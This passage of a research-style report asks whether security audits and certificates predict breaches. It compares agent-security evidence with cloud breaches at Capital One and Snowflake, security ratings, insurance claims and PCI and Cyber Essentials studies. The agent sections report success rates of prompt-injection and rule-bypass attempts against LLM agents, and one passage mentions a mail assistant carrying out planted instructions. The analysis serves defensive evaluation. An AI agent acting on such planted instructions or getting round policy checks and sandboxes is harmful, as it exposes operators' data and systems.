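*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) counts unsafe actions. Its system, which combines a policy check with a sandbox, let through 9 of 117 attempts to bypass the rules (7.7%) and blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). A baseline that relied on Claude Opus 5 blocked only 1 of 30 legitimate tasks but let through 53 of 59 bypass attempts. The two were tested on different samples, so the results show the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size.

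Two mismatched settings caused the blocked tasks. The policy check allowed the agent to write to both its workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. The policy check never wrongly refused a task, so correcting the mismatch might recover some of the lost work without loosening the policy. An audit that compared the folders each setting allowed could find the mismatch.

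*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. Until more studies do so, an operator can't tell from an audit finding whether the repair will stop the agent from completing one task in a hundred or one in nine.

### Ranking the settings by causal evidence

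The ranking below places experiments that changed one setting and measured harm above those that changed several things at once or measured something else.

| Setting | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approval tied to the exact description | Harm fell from 15 of 16 sessions to 0 of 16 | Strong, for one attack |
| Test database separate from the live one | Harm fell from about half of sessions to 0 of 15 | Strong, but varies by model |
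| Vendor's injection safeguards on | Browser hijacking fell from 31.5% to 0.5% | Strong, from the vendor's own tests |
| Instruction to resist injection | Success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% | Fairly strong, with uneven side effects |
| Enforced approval of actions | No harm in 135 sessions | Moderate, since the approver was ideal |
| Recent model | 83.2% to 7.1% between two small Claude models | Moderate, since much else changed |
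| Fewer tools and permissions | Smaller blast radius | Moderate for reach, weak for harm |
| Command allowlist | Little harm until the action changed form | Weak |
| Written rule about a hazard | Harm stayed at 67% to 80% | Weak |
| Large model | Results conflict between benchmarks | Weak |

These experiments don't isolate several of the settings that OpenClaw's audit rates as critical or warns about. None of them compares an exposed gateway with a closed one, readable configuration files with private ones, or a long password with a short one, and none turns a sandbox on and off with everything else fixed. The policy system above includes a sandbox, but its results don't separate the sandbox's effect from that of the policy check.

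This gap matters less for the gateway than it might seem, because no experiment is needed to show that anyone who connects to a gateway that accepts commands without a password can use it. The operator doesn't know how likely it is that someone harmful will connect, and a laboratory experiment can't measure that.

The sandbox's benefit, by contrast, depends on what the agent does. A sandbox would protect the office computer from a bad delete command, but not the firm's mailbox if the assistant can still reach it through a mail tool. Researchers could measure this by running the existing replications with the sandbox on and off. Wang and colleagues have released their code, and they spent an average of $3.28 to build each replication and run it on five models.

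## Cloud breaches caused by misconfiguration

Cloud computing offers the closest long record of how often real attackers find and use bad settings, which a laboratory experiment can't measure. Firms rent servers and storage from a provider such as Amazon. The provider runs the machines, and the customer decides who can reach them and what each program may do. Similarly, the operator of an AI agent uses software that someone else wrote and is responsible for setting its controls.

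The cloud has also had automated audits for about a decade. Kapil Thangavelu created Cloud Custodian, an open-source rules engine, at the US bank Capital One in 2016, according to CNCF (2022), the industry foundation that now hosts it. Each policy names a type of resource, a condition to look for, and an action, which can be a warning or an automatic repair. CNCF's *A decade of governance* (2026) argues that such checks have become necessary now that AI agents write and deploy cloud infrastructure themselves, though the foundation is promoting its own project.

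The comparison between cloud systems and agents has one large weakness, because settings determine less of what an agent does. If a storage folder is set to block strangers, it blocks all of them, however they word their requests. But an agent with permission to send email chooses what to send and to whom, and a stranger's wording can influence that choice. Cloud systems should therefore be easier to audit than agents, since more of what can go wrong is visible in their settings. Where audits have failed in the cloud, they are unlikely to do better on agents.

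### The Capital One breach, step by step

In March 2019 an outsider copied the personal data of about 106 million people from storage that Capital One rented from Amazon. The bank had moved to the cloud earlier than most and had worked with Amazon on a security model for it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) charged Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, and a jury convicted Thompson in 2022. An FBI agent, Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, had already set out the commands and dates. Neto, Madnick and colleagues, in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, pieced together the technical details from the court records and published analyses. The attack went as follows:

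1. Thompson built scanners that searched Amazon customers' servers for a fault in their web application firewalls, which are programs that filter requests to a website. A faulty firewall let commands from outside reach the server, which then carried them out.
2. At Capital One, Thompson got the firewall to pass a request to Amazon's metadata service. This is an internal service from which a rented server collects temporary keys. It returned the keys to the firewall's own role, meaning the account whose permissions the firewall used.
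3. On 22 March, Thompson used those keys to list the bank's storage folders, which Amazon calls buckets. A file that Thompson posted online in April contained more than 700 bucket names.
4. The same day, Thompson copied nearly 30 GB of credit card applications from buckets that the role had permission to read.

Thompson connected through Tor and a commercial VPN, both of which conceal a visitor's IP address. Logs recorded the commands, but nobody at the bank noticed them. The bank learned of the theft 117 days later, on 17 July, when a stranger emailed its address for reporting security problems.

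The firewall was a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. It was authorized to get the keys, and it fetched them for Thompson, who was not. Capital One had encrypted some of the data or replaced it with stand-in values, but said that the particular circumstances of the break-in "also enabled the decrypting of data". According to Martini, the stolen files included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

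### What a rule-based audit would have flagged

Most of the damage came from two faults. The firewall relayed requests it should have blocked, and its role had access to customer data that a firewall has little need to read. The faults were in different places, so a single audit might not have checked both.

| Weakness | Where it was | What an automated check could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall relayed outside requests | The firewall's own configuration | An outside scan could find it, but an audit of the cloud account would probably miss it |
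| Firewall's role could list buckets and read customer files | Permissions in the cloud account | Flag it, given a rule on what a firewall needs |
| Metadata service gave keys to any request from the server | Amazon's design | Nothing, as Amazon didn't yet offer a stricter version |
| Nobody reacted to the role's unusual behaviour | Monitoring and staff | Check that alerts were on, but not that anyone read them |

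The best-known rule in cloud auditing flags storage that is open to the public. It would not have flagged these buckets, because Thompson needed the role's keys to read them.

Automated software could detect the firewall fault. Thompson's scanners found it at enough organisations for Thompson to steal data from more than 30 of them. For this one attacker, the fault predicted an attack about as well as any audit finding could, because Thompson chose victims by looking for it. The indictment doesn't give the number of servers with the fault that Thompson left alone, so we can't use it to work out how dangerous the fault was in general.

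Fixing the role's permissions would have been more useful. Thompson could still have tricked the firewall, but the keys she got would have opened very little. A rule against excess permissions would have been hard to use on its own, because so many programs have more than they need. But an audit that compared permissions with the activity in the logs could have reported an unused permission on a server that anyone on the internet could contact. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not normally list buckets.

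Commentators disagree about whether the bank should have caught this with its own tool, Cloud Custodian. A commentary in Security Magazine argued that the tool should have alerted someone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* calls the breach arguably the first high-profile one to use this technique and rates the bank's chances of catching it as slim. The Alliance has a good case on the firewall but a weaker one on the role's permissions, because nobody needs to foresee a particular attack to decide that a firewall shouldn't read credit card applications. Cloud Custodian checks only what somebody has written a rule for, and the public record doesn't establish whether any of the bank's policies covered the server.

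Neto and colleagues listed the controls from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework that might have stopped each step of the attack. The list has 61 entries, with some controls appearing several times. One of them, monitoring for unauthorised people and software, applies to every step. The list is poor evidence that a checklist would have prevented the breach, because almost any breach will have violated some part of such a broad framework. Their narrower finding is more convincing. The bank had applied the framework's requirement to manage credentials but not the one on least privilege, so an auditor could have correctly marked the first as met.

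### Findings that nobody acted on

The bank also had human internal auditors. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), from the US regulator of national banks, found that they had missed numerous weaknesses in the cloud systems and had not effectively reported the ones they found. When they did raise certain concerns, the board failed to hold managers accountable for them. The regulator traced the problems to about 2015, when the bank began moving to the cloud without an effective risk assessment, and also criticised how the bank handled alerts.

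Capital One paid an $80 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. When it announced the penalty, the OCC (2020) credited the bank for notifying customers and making repairs. The OCC later released the bank from the consent order (American Banker, *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*).

The order doesn't name the firewall or the role, so acting on the department's concerns might not have stopped Thompson. But the order does make it hard to blame the breach on a lack of auditing. The bank had auditors, logs, alerts and a rules engine that other companies later adopted.

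### An open folder

Some leaks happen without an attacker tricking a firewall or stealing a key. In June 2017 the security firm UpGuard found data on about 198 million US voters in an Amazon bucket that anyone could open without a password. Deep Root Analytics, a data firm working for the Republican Party, had left the bucket public.

An audit easily catches a storage bucket left open to the public, because the setting is in the cloud account and means the same thing for every customer. Closing the bucket blocks everyone who doesn't have a key. The auditor only needs to know whether the owner meant the contents to be public, as with the images on a website. Moltbook's open database was the same kind of fault in a product for agents.

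At Capital One, by contrast, each part of the configuration looked fairly ordinary. Many firms put a firewall on the internet, and many programs have a role that can read storage. The danger came from the combination, as it does with the lethal trifecta in agents. A firm that has closed all its public buckets has dealt with the easy cases, but its clean report is very weak evidence that it has no dangerous combinations.

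### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake is a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse large datasets. In April 2024 a criminal group began logging in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's compromised credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems. Malware on other computers had collected the passwords, in some cases years earlier.

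According to Mandiant, quoted in TechTarget, three settings let the old passwords work. The accounts did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Many customers had not changed the passwords for as long as four years. They also had not limited logins to trusted network addresses, the restriction that seems to have protected Okta from the Drift thieves. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

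An auditor could have flagged all three settings without knowing anything about the customer's business, but could not have told from them which accounts were about to lose data, because that depended on whether a criminal already had the password. Mandiant found that credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had been exposed earlier. An auditor who checked usernames against collections of leaked passwords could therefore have listed the most urgent cases first, but that information, like a description of an agent's task, is not in the settings.

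Missing MFA clearly contributed to these thefts, since MFA would have required more than a password. But the published accounts leave out the customers who had no MFA and lost nothing, so it is unknown how well missing MFA predicted the thefts.

### Shares that depend on the definition

Published figures on the causes of cloud breaches measure different things, so they don't establish what fraction misconfiguration causes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise "underpinned 83% of compromises" in the second half of 2025, meaning that the attacker got in as a legitimate user, for example by persuading an employee over the phone to give up access or by stealing tokens from a connected service. The report highlights unpatched software that customers run themselves and firewall rules that customers have made too permissive as ways attackers first get in.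 Microsoft, as noted earlier, attributes more than half of successful attacks on cloud workloads to misconfiguration.

These two figures are compatible because one breach can belong in both groups. The Snowflake attackers used stolen passwords, which is identity compromise, but they succeeded because MFA was off, which is a configuration setting. Capital One's breach began with a misconfigured firewall and continued with stolen keys. The share attributed to each cause therefore depends on which step of the attack the analyst counts. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* discussed credential compromise and misconfiguration together as failures of basic security.

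Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, probably the most widely cited source for the share of breaches due to each cause, counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed. It classes misconfiguration as an error by the victim's staff and the use of stolen credentials as hacking, so the Snowflake thefts fall under hacking, even though a configuration audit could have prompted a fix that would have stopped them. A low share for misconfiguration in Verizon's data would therefore not mean that settings matter little.

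Like Microsoft's figure, the other shares don't measure how likely a bad setting is to lead to a breach, because they leave out firms that had the same settings but no breach.

### "The customer's fault"

In 2019, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. It had earlier predicted 95% through 2020. Articles and sales material often present the 99% figure as a finding, but both figures were forecasts, not counts of past breaches.

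Checking the forecast now would require an agreed way to assign fault, and the Capital One case shows that this is difficult. Amazon blamed the bank's firewall. In a statement in Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), it denied that its metadata service had caused the breach "in any way". *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* describes a lawsuit that accused Amazon of failing to address known vulnerabilities. In November 2019 Amazon released a second version of the metadata service, which provides keys only to a requester that has first obtained a token. Obtaining the token requires a type of request that an attacker usually can't relay through a firewall.

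Amazon was right that the customer had misconfigured the firewall, but a change on Amazon's side would probably have stopped the attack. Similarly, Snowflake's customers lost their own passwords and left MFA off, but Snowflake had built a service that accepted a password alone. When several repairs would each have prevented a breach, naming one party as responsible settles who pays but doesn't help much in choosing the most effective repair.

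Cloud providers also write much of the evidence. Google's report states that its underlying infrastructure "remains secure" while attackers target what customers run on it. This may well be true, but Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### Safer defaults and better audits

Cloud providers have increasingly made default settings safer instead of relying on customers to find and correct bad ones. Amazon S3 buckets were always private by default, but a customer could expose one with a single careless change. Since April 2023, Amazon has also blocked public access to every new bucket by default. The owner must remove that block before making the bucket public, so one careless change is no longer enough to expose it.

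Snowflake responded slowly to the thefts. It made MFA the default for people using accounts created from October 2024 and raised the minimum length of new passwords from 8 characters to 14. It also released Trust Center, a tool that checks a customer's account for risky settings. Snowflake then promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025, but *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* gives October 2026 as the final date, two and a half years after the thefts began. That date is two months later than in Snowflake's most recent previous plan, because customers had found the milestones too complicated.

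The October 2024 default did nothing for the accounts that criminals had been robbing, since those already existed. This is the main limit of a safer default, and it is where audits still have a job. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 existing accounts lack MFA, 40% of their owners run an audit, the audit reports 95% of the faults, and the owners repair half of what it reports:

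1,000 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 190 accounts repaired

A new default doesn't fix any of the 1,000 existing accounts. But if customers open 500 more accounts over the next year and turn MFA off on 5% of them, the default protects the other 475 without anyone having to run a tool, read a report or decide to act. Making the setting compulsory, as Snowflake eventually planned, covers both existing and new accounts, but it breaks whatever depended on the old behaviour.

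The case for safer defaults rests far more on this kind of reasoning than on measured results. Counting leaks before and after April 2023 would not isolate the effect of Amazon's block, because old buckets kept their settings and customers were also buying better audit tools. Even so, the reasoning is strong, because safer defaults protect customers who never think about security and are the least likely to run an audit.

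Some audit tools can also repair the problems they find. A firm can use Cloud Custodian this way to apply its own defaults to old accounts as well as new ones. OpenClaw's `--fix` option repairs much less.

### What carries over to agents

The lesson about the firewall's role applies to agents almost unchanged. The small firm's mail assistant will read requests from strangers, just as Capital One's firewall did, and it may carry one out. If its token opens only the invoice folder, the loss is limited to that folder, whether the cause was a planted instruction, a stolen key or the model's own mistake. The firm has to restrict the token in the mail or storage account that issued it. OpenClaw's self-audit doesn't read that account's settings, so someone has to review them together with OpenClaw's.

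Snowflake's fix, requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), works less well for agents. An agent running unattended can't enter a code from a phone, and Snowflake exempted service users, the accounts that programs use, from its 2024 MFA requirement. Its later plan bars those accounts from using passwords. For an agent, the nearest substitutes are keys that expire quickly and a list of network addresses from which those keys can be used, and an audit can check both settings.

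Safer defaults should work well for some agent settings, but they protect very few owners when most immediately switch them off. Few owners need a gateway that accepts strangers without a login, so requiring a login inconveniences few of them. Mage AI made that change after attackers had used its open control page. Blocking public storage caused little inconvenience for the same reason. But a mail assistant needs to read mail from outsiders, and OpenClaw keeps full command execution as its default because its developers expect owners to want it.

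Agents may be harder to monitor than Capital One's firewall was. The firewall's role did not normally list buckets, so a single command to list them would have been good evidence of an intruder to anyone watching for it. A mail assistant, by contrast, might search an archive on Monday and build a spreadsheet on Tuesday because its owner asked. An alarm for anything it hasn't done before would go off constantly unless the firm first narrows what the assistant is allowed to do.

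## Whether ratings and certificates predict breaches

Accounts of cloud breaches usually leave out the firms that had the same bad settings and lost nothing. Studies of security ratings and insurance claims include such firms, so they can test whether organisations with worse results later suffer more harm. These studies cover whole organisations rather than AI agents, but a study of agents would face much the same statistical problems.

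### Forecasting breaches from outside the network

A security rating scores an organisation on what outsiders can observe about its network. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tested how well such observations predict breaches. They gave a statistical model 258 measurements of each network:

- Five cover misconfiguration, such as the share of the network's web certificates that browsers don't trust.
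- 180 are daily counts, over 60 days, of the network's addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning.
- 72 summarise those counts, for example by how long the bad periods lasted and how often they returned.
- One is the network's size.

The outcome data came from three public collections and covered more than 1,000 reported incidents between August 2013 and December 2014. The researchers trained the model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones. It flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and 10% of the others.

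These rates are much less impressive once the rarity of incidents comes in. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 victims and nearly 3 million other networks. With 1,000 victims and 2.9 million others, the model would sort them like this:

| | Reported incident | No reported incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 290,000 | 290,900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 2,610,000 | 2,610,100 |

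Precision is 900 / 290,900, or about 0.3%. A stricter threshold, which caught 88% of victims and flagged 4% of the rest, would raise it only to about 0.75%. Many incidents go unreported, so some apparent false alarms were probably real victims. But even with ten times as many victims, caught at the same rate, precision would be about 3%.

In the table, one in 323 flagged networks has an incident, compared with about one in 26,000 unflagged networks. That difference is large enough that the forecast can still be useful, for example to an insurer setting prices for thousands of customers. But a firm that drops a supplier because of a flag will almost always drop one that would have had no reported incident.

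Liu and colleagues point out that a rule that called every network safe would be right more than 99% of the time, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that a rating can predict breaches.

### How well misconfiguration predicted on its own

The five misconfiguration measures are this study's closest equivalent to a configuration audit. When the researchers trained the model on one group of measurements at a time, these five predicted breaches worst, behind even the size of the network. The best group summarised how long malicious activity lasted and how often it came back, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of how well an organisation responds to trouble.

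Misconfiguration data added a good deal when the model also had all the other data, and it then ranked as the most important group. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers had only one snapshot of each fault, from the first half of 2013, while the blacklist data was much more recent.

The study doesn't show or claim that these faults cause breaches. Untrusted certificates were the most informative of the five, probably because most of the incidents involved websites and a bad certificate suggests that nobody is looking after the site. A firm that replaced its certificates to improve its rating would get a lower predicted risk from the model, even if its staff fixed nothing else they had neglected.

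Part of the model's success may also come from how the researchers matched incidents to networks. They counted Linode's entire network as the victim when someone defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which Linode hosted. A large host has more blacklisted addresses than a small firm, and more customers who might have an incident.

Two of the authors were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics, and the paper suggests that businesses could use its method to vet suppliers and price insurance.

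### Security controls and insurance claims

Insurers have data that outsiders lack, because they ask customers about their security and later see who makes a claim. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The outcome also includes notices of events that led to no insured loss. For each control, the report gives a "signal strength":

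S = Pr(event | control absent) / Pr(event | control present)

A value above 1 means that organisations without the control had more events. The highest value, 5.58, is for a question about whether the organisation's tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings". This supports the idea that settings matter, but the question is about software that restores settings automatically, which is more than an audit does if it only reports bad ones.

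A high signal strength doesn't make a control the best place for new effort, because nearly everyone may have it already. If a share u of organisations lack the control, and the whole difference in events is due to the control, then giving it to all of them would prevent this share of events:

u(S − 1) / (1 + u(S − 1))

For enforced settings, u is 0.04, so the result is 0.183 / 1.183, or 15%. Applying the formula to some of the other controls gives a different order of priority:

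| Control | Signal strength | Organisations that have it | Events prevented if all had it, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managed administrator rights on office computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on office computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Yearly test with fake phishing emails | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |

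These controls tend to occur together, so the figures in the last column can't be added up. The figures are also valid only if the controls explain the whole difference, which is very unlikely. For example, the 4% of organisations without enforced settings may also lack an IT department, which could explain part of the difference.

The clearest reason for caution is the results for multi-factor authentication (MFA). Requiring MFA for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, but the figure was 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. Taken literally, the 0.85 means that organisations requiring MFA for administrator accounts had about 18% more events. Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect, and reports a better score of 1.44 for organisations that had all three requirements.

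MFA is unlikely to cause attacks. More plausibly, larger organisations, or those that had already been attacked, were more likely both to adopt it and to make a claim. If such differences between organisations can lower a useful control's score below 1, they can just as easily raise another's far above it. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation, so its scores don't separate a control's effect from these differences.

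Another weakness of the questionnaire is that organisations have a reason to answer yes, because insurers require many of these controls for cover. Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker and consultancy, and earns money from clients who want to look like better risks.

The company's later results point even more strongly towards general competence. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), organisations that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material one. Rehearsing may lead staff to find and fix weaknesses, but it doesn't itself block an attacker. Marsh ranks this control fifth, behind hardening (applying secure settings) and three others. Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, ranks it fourth in the same research, and the subheading of Risk &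 Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts it first. Because these rankings disagree, the exact order is a poor basis for budget decisions.

By 2025, simply having a control also distinguished organisations less than before. Risk & Insurance reports that the share with endpoint detection, software that watches computers for signs of an attack, had risen from 82% to 91%. Coverage still made a difference, as each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with the software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. An audit rule that checks only whether a protection is switched on will likewise tend to lose predictive value as more operators switch it on.

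### Claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate that covers five areas of technical control. Organisations assess themselves, and an assessor verifies their answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims than uncertified holders of the same policy.

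The figure has since grown to 92%. A minister gave this number in a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said "we can now prove" the scheme's effectiveness. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from the national cyber security agency NCSC, also gives 92%. 80% fewer claims means that uncertified organisations claimed 5 times as often as certified ones, and 92% fewer means 12.5 times as often.

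The comparison is good evidence that the certificate predicts fewer claims among holders of this policy. It is much weaker evidence that certification prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to apply. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million that could. Certified organisations in Pye Tait Consulting's survey thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. The evaluation warns that these organisations may be more inclined to be secure, or overconfident.

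The insurance may also distort the numbers. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Some already have a larger policy elsewhere and would presumably claim on that instead. Uncertified organisations that took out the same cover may have done so because they expected to need it. Either pattern would lead to fewer claims from certified organisations even if they were attacked just as often.

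The minister also said that organisations requiring the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The evaluation published the same day offers little support for this. Of 315 organisations that answered a question about it, 8% had noticed a reduction in such incidents, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say.

The scheme's controls probably account for some of the difference in claims. Pye Tait Consulting also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could use over the internet. If the controls halved claims, selection and the insurance rules would have to explain a further factor of 2.5 to reach the 80% figure, and 6.25 to reach 92%. A government could measure the effect of certification by offering free help with it to a random half of the firms that asked,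 then comparing incidents in the two groups.

### Security problems under full compliance

A certificate can fail because the organisation doesn't meet the standard or because the standard is inadequate. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined the second possibility in *Compliance Cautions*. Six researchers went through three US standards line by line, looking for problems that would remain if an organisation did exactly what each one required. They then asked four experts who worked with these standards to check a sample of the problems.

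| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" means the expert had seen the problem, or its consequences, in a real organisation. Nearly all the confirmations concern tax data and payment cards. The grid expert, who had helped write that set of standards, said other documents in the set covered some of the gaps. The researchers also favoured the most serious problems when choosing the sample, so the 73% confirmation rate doesn't necessarily apply to all 148 problems.

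The tax standard has a problem similar to that of unregistered agents. It requires an inventory of devices but doesn't require anyone to compare it with a list of the devices that should be there, so an intruder's computer could end up listed as legitimate. New York City's cyber security agency avoids this with a tool that raises an alert whenever a new device joins its networks, but the standard doesn't require one.

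The payment card standard gave firms a reason to drop protections. Assessors had to perform certain extra checks only if a firm used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so the safest way to pass was to drop the protection that triggered them. OpenClaw's self-audit has a small version of the same flaw. It warns about inactive Docker settings, but an operator can clear the warning by deleting the settings and leaving the agent unsandboxed.

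Penalties can also discourage honesty. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that the regulator fines utilities even for faults they report themselves. A utility that looks for weaknesses beyond what the standard requires therefore risks being fined for any it finds.

All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists. The New York team spent about four months preparing for one inspection, and a payment card assessor said that firms typically put one or two people on repairs for the 30 to 40 days beforehand. Because organisations prepare this way, an announced audit measures them at their best.

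This study counts the problems that remain, not the ones that the standards removed, so it doesn't show that compliance is useless. It did lead the council that maintains the payment card standard to agree to fix one gap. The standard had applied only to the part of a network that held card data, and the next version would cover the whole network.

### Certificates for a shop full of faults

Certifiers can also be lax in applying a sound standard. Most online shops show that they meet the payment card standard by completing a questionnaire and paying a company to scan them every quarter. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working online shop with 35 planted faults. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29.

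They ordered scans from six services, fixed only what each service insisted on, and repeated this until the shop passed. Two of the services used the same scanning system, so they share a row:

| Price of the service | Approved by the card industry | Faults found, of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
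| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had major faults. Price was a poor guide, since the most expensive service left more faults than one that cost less than a tenth as much.

Some of this was a failure to detect. None of the services noticed that customers' login details were sent without encryption, and none found either of two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form. They missed these flaws even though the busiest scan sent the shop 147,038 requests.

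The remaining failures came from not acting on what the scanners had found. All six services reported that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a repair. Measuring a scanner's recall would not reveal this problem, because the fault is in what the report requires the shop to fix. Shops also have a reason to prefer a service that passes them easily, which gives services a reason to be lenient to keep their customers.

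Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shops for 17 faults that they could test for without disrupting the sites, and found that 86% had at least one that should have disqualified them. They assumed that these shops had passed a scan, because banks require it, but did not see their certificates.

The 86% also includes faults that differ greatly in severity. The most common, found at 63% of shops, was loading scripts from other sites without checking whether anyone had altered them. Only 14% sent sensitive information unencrypted, and 9% had a vulnerable version of a remote login program. As with scanners that flag nearly every tool server, failing a test that 86% of shops fail can raise the estimated chance of a breach by a factor of at most 1 / 0.86, or 1.16.

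### Target, and the reply that a firm had stopped complying

Auditors certified the US retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013. That November, a breach at Target exposed 40 million payment cards. The attackers got in through one of its contractors, according to Liu and colleagues. Their own model also missed the breach, giving Target a score of 0.84 when the example threshold was 0.85, but it would have caught four other large breaches of 2014.

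A single breach soon after a passed audit proves that certified firms can still be breached, but it doesn't show how well certificates predict breaches. Measuring that requires comparing breach rates between certified and uncertified firms of similar size and business.

Defenders of a standard can reply that a firm like Target must have stopped complying by the time of the attack, and in a given case they could well be right. Stevens and colleagues describe organisations that tidy up before an audit and then neglect security until the next one, and two months is long enough for a network to change.

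As a general defence, however, the reply is too easy. The payment card standard has 851 controls. Suppose that a careful firm meets each one on 99.9% of days, and that lapses are independent of one another. The chance that it meets all of them on a given day is

0.999^851 = 0.43

A thorough investigator would therefore find a lapse at 57% of such firms, whether or not anyone had attacked them. If the firms met each control on 99% of days, the investigator would almost always find one. A lapse found after a breach is weak evidence that it caused the breach, for the same reason that a list of 61 framework entries explains little about the Capital One breach.

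If every breach is treated as proof that the firm wasn't complying, the claim that compliant firms don't suffer breaches is true by definition. It doesn't help a buyer, who has to decide before anyone knows whether there will be a breach. A fair test would record whether each firm held a certificate on a fixed date and compare later breaches with that record, even if investigators then found that a breached firm hadn't been complying.

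The reply also doesn't touch the problems that remain when a firm follows every line of the standard.

### Designing the same test for agents

A prediction study of agents could copy much of this by saving each agent's audit report on a fixed date, following the agent for a year, and collecting incidents from a source that doesn't depend on the audit. Insurers are well placed to run such a study because they already match questionnaire answers with claims. They could ask for the audit's machine-readable output instead of a questionnaire, which would reduce the temptation to falsely answer yes.

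Once the audit's output affected the price of insurance, operators would again be tempted to make their systems look safer than they are. They could suppress findings or rename a small model. The insurer would also need to see the suppressed findings, and would probably need to carry out an occasional inspection.

A study needs more agents when the harm is rarer. About 750 in each group would be enough to distinguish a leak rate of 3% from one of 6%, but distinguishing 0.3% from 0.6% would take about 7,800 in each. Reports of near misses, such as a deletion that a person stopped in time, would give researchers more events to study, though careful operators might report more of them.

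An audit score should also predict harm better than a simple measure does. The misconfiguration measures of Liu and colleagues did not predict breaches better than network size did. For agents, the simple measure might be the number of tools an agent has or the number of tasks it performs in a month. If such a count predicts harm as well as the audit does, the audit adds nothing for an insurer, though an operator may still have good reason to fix the problems it finds.

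The network study also suggests that the most promising measure may be how well an operator responds to trouble, which a single audit can't show. An audit tool that kept dated reports could record how many days each finding stayed open and how often a repaired setting became unsafe again. An open gateway at the small firm with the mail assistant would then count for much less if somebody closed it the same afternoon than if it had been open since March.

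## How people act on findings and clean reports

An audit reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds. There don't seem to be any published figures on how many agent-audit findings operators fix. The nearest evidence comes from static analysis of ordinary code, which has given programmers warnings for decades. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (Chang, 2025) reports that programmers often ignore or suppress these warnings because they lack time, think the warning doesn't matter, or are tired of getting them.

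### Findings that nobody repairs

Ignoring a warning can be sensible. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) cites false alarm rates of up to 90% for static analysis tools, and about half of the findings from CatchBench's rule scanner for agents were wrong. Acting on a false alarm can also do damage. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a warning about an unused field for which the fix recommended in the tool's documentation would break the program. A later version of the tool made an exception for this case.

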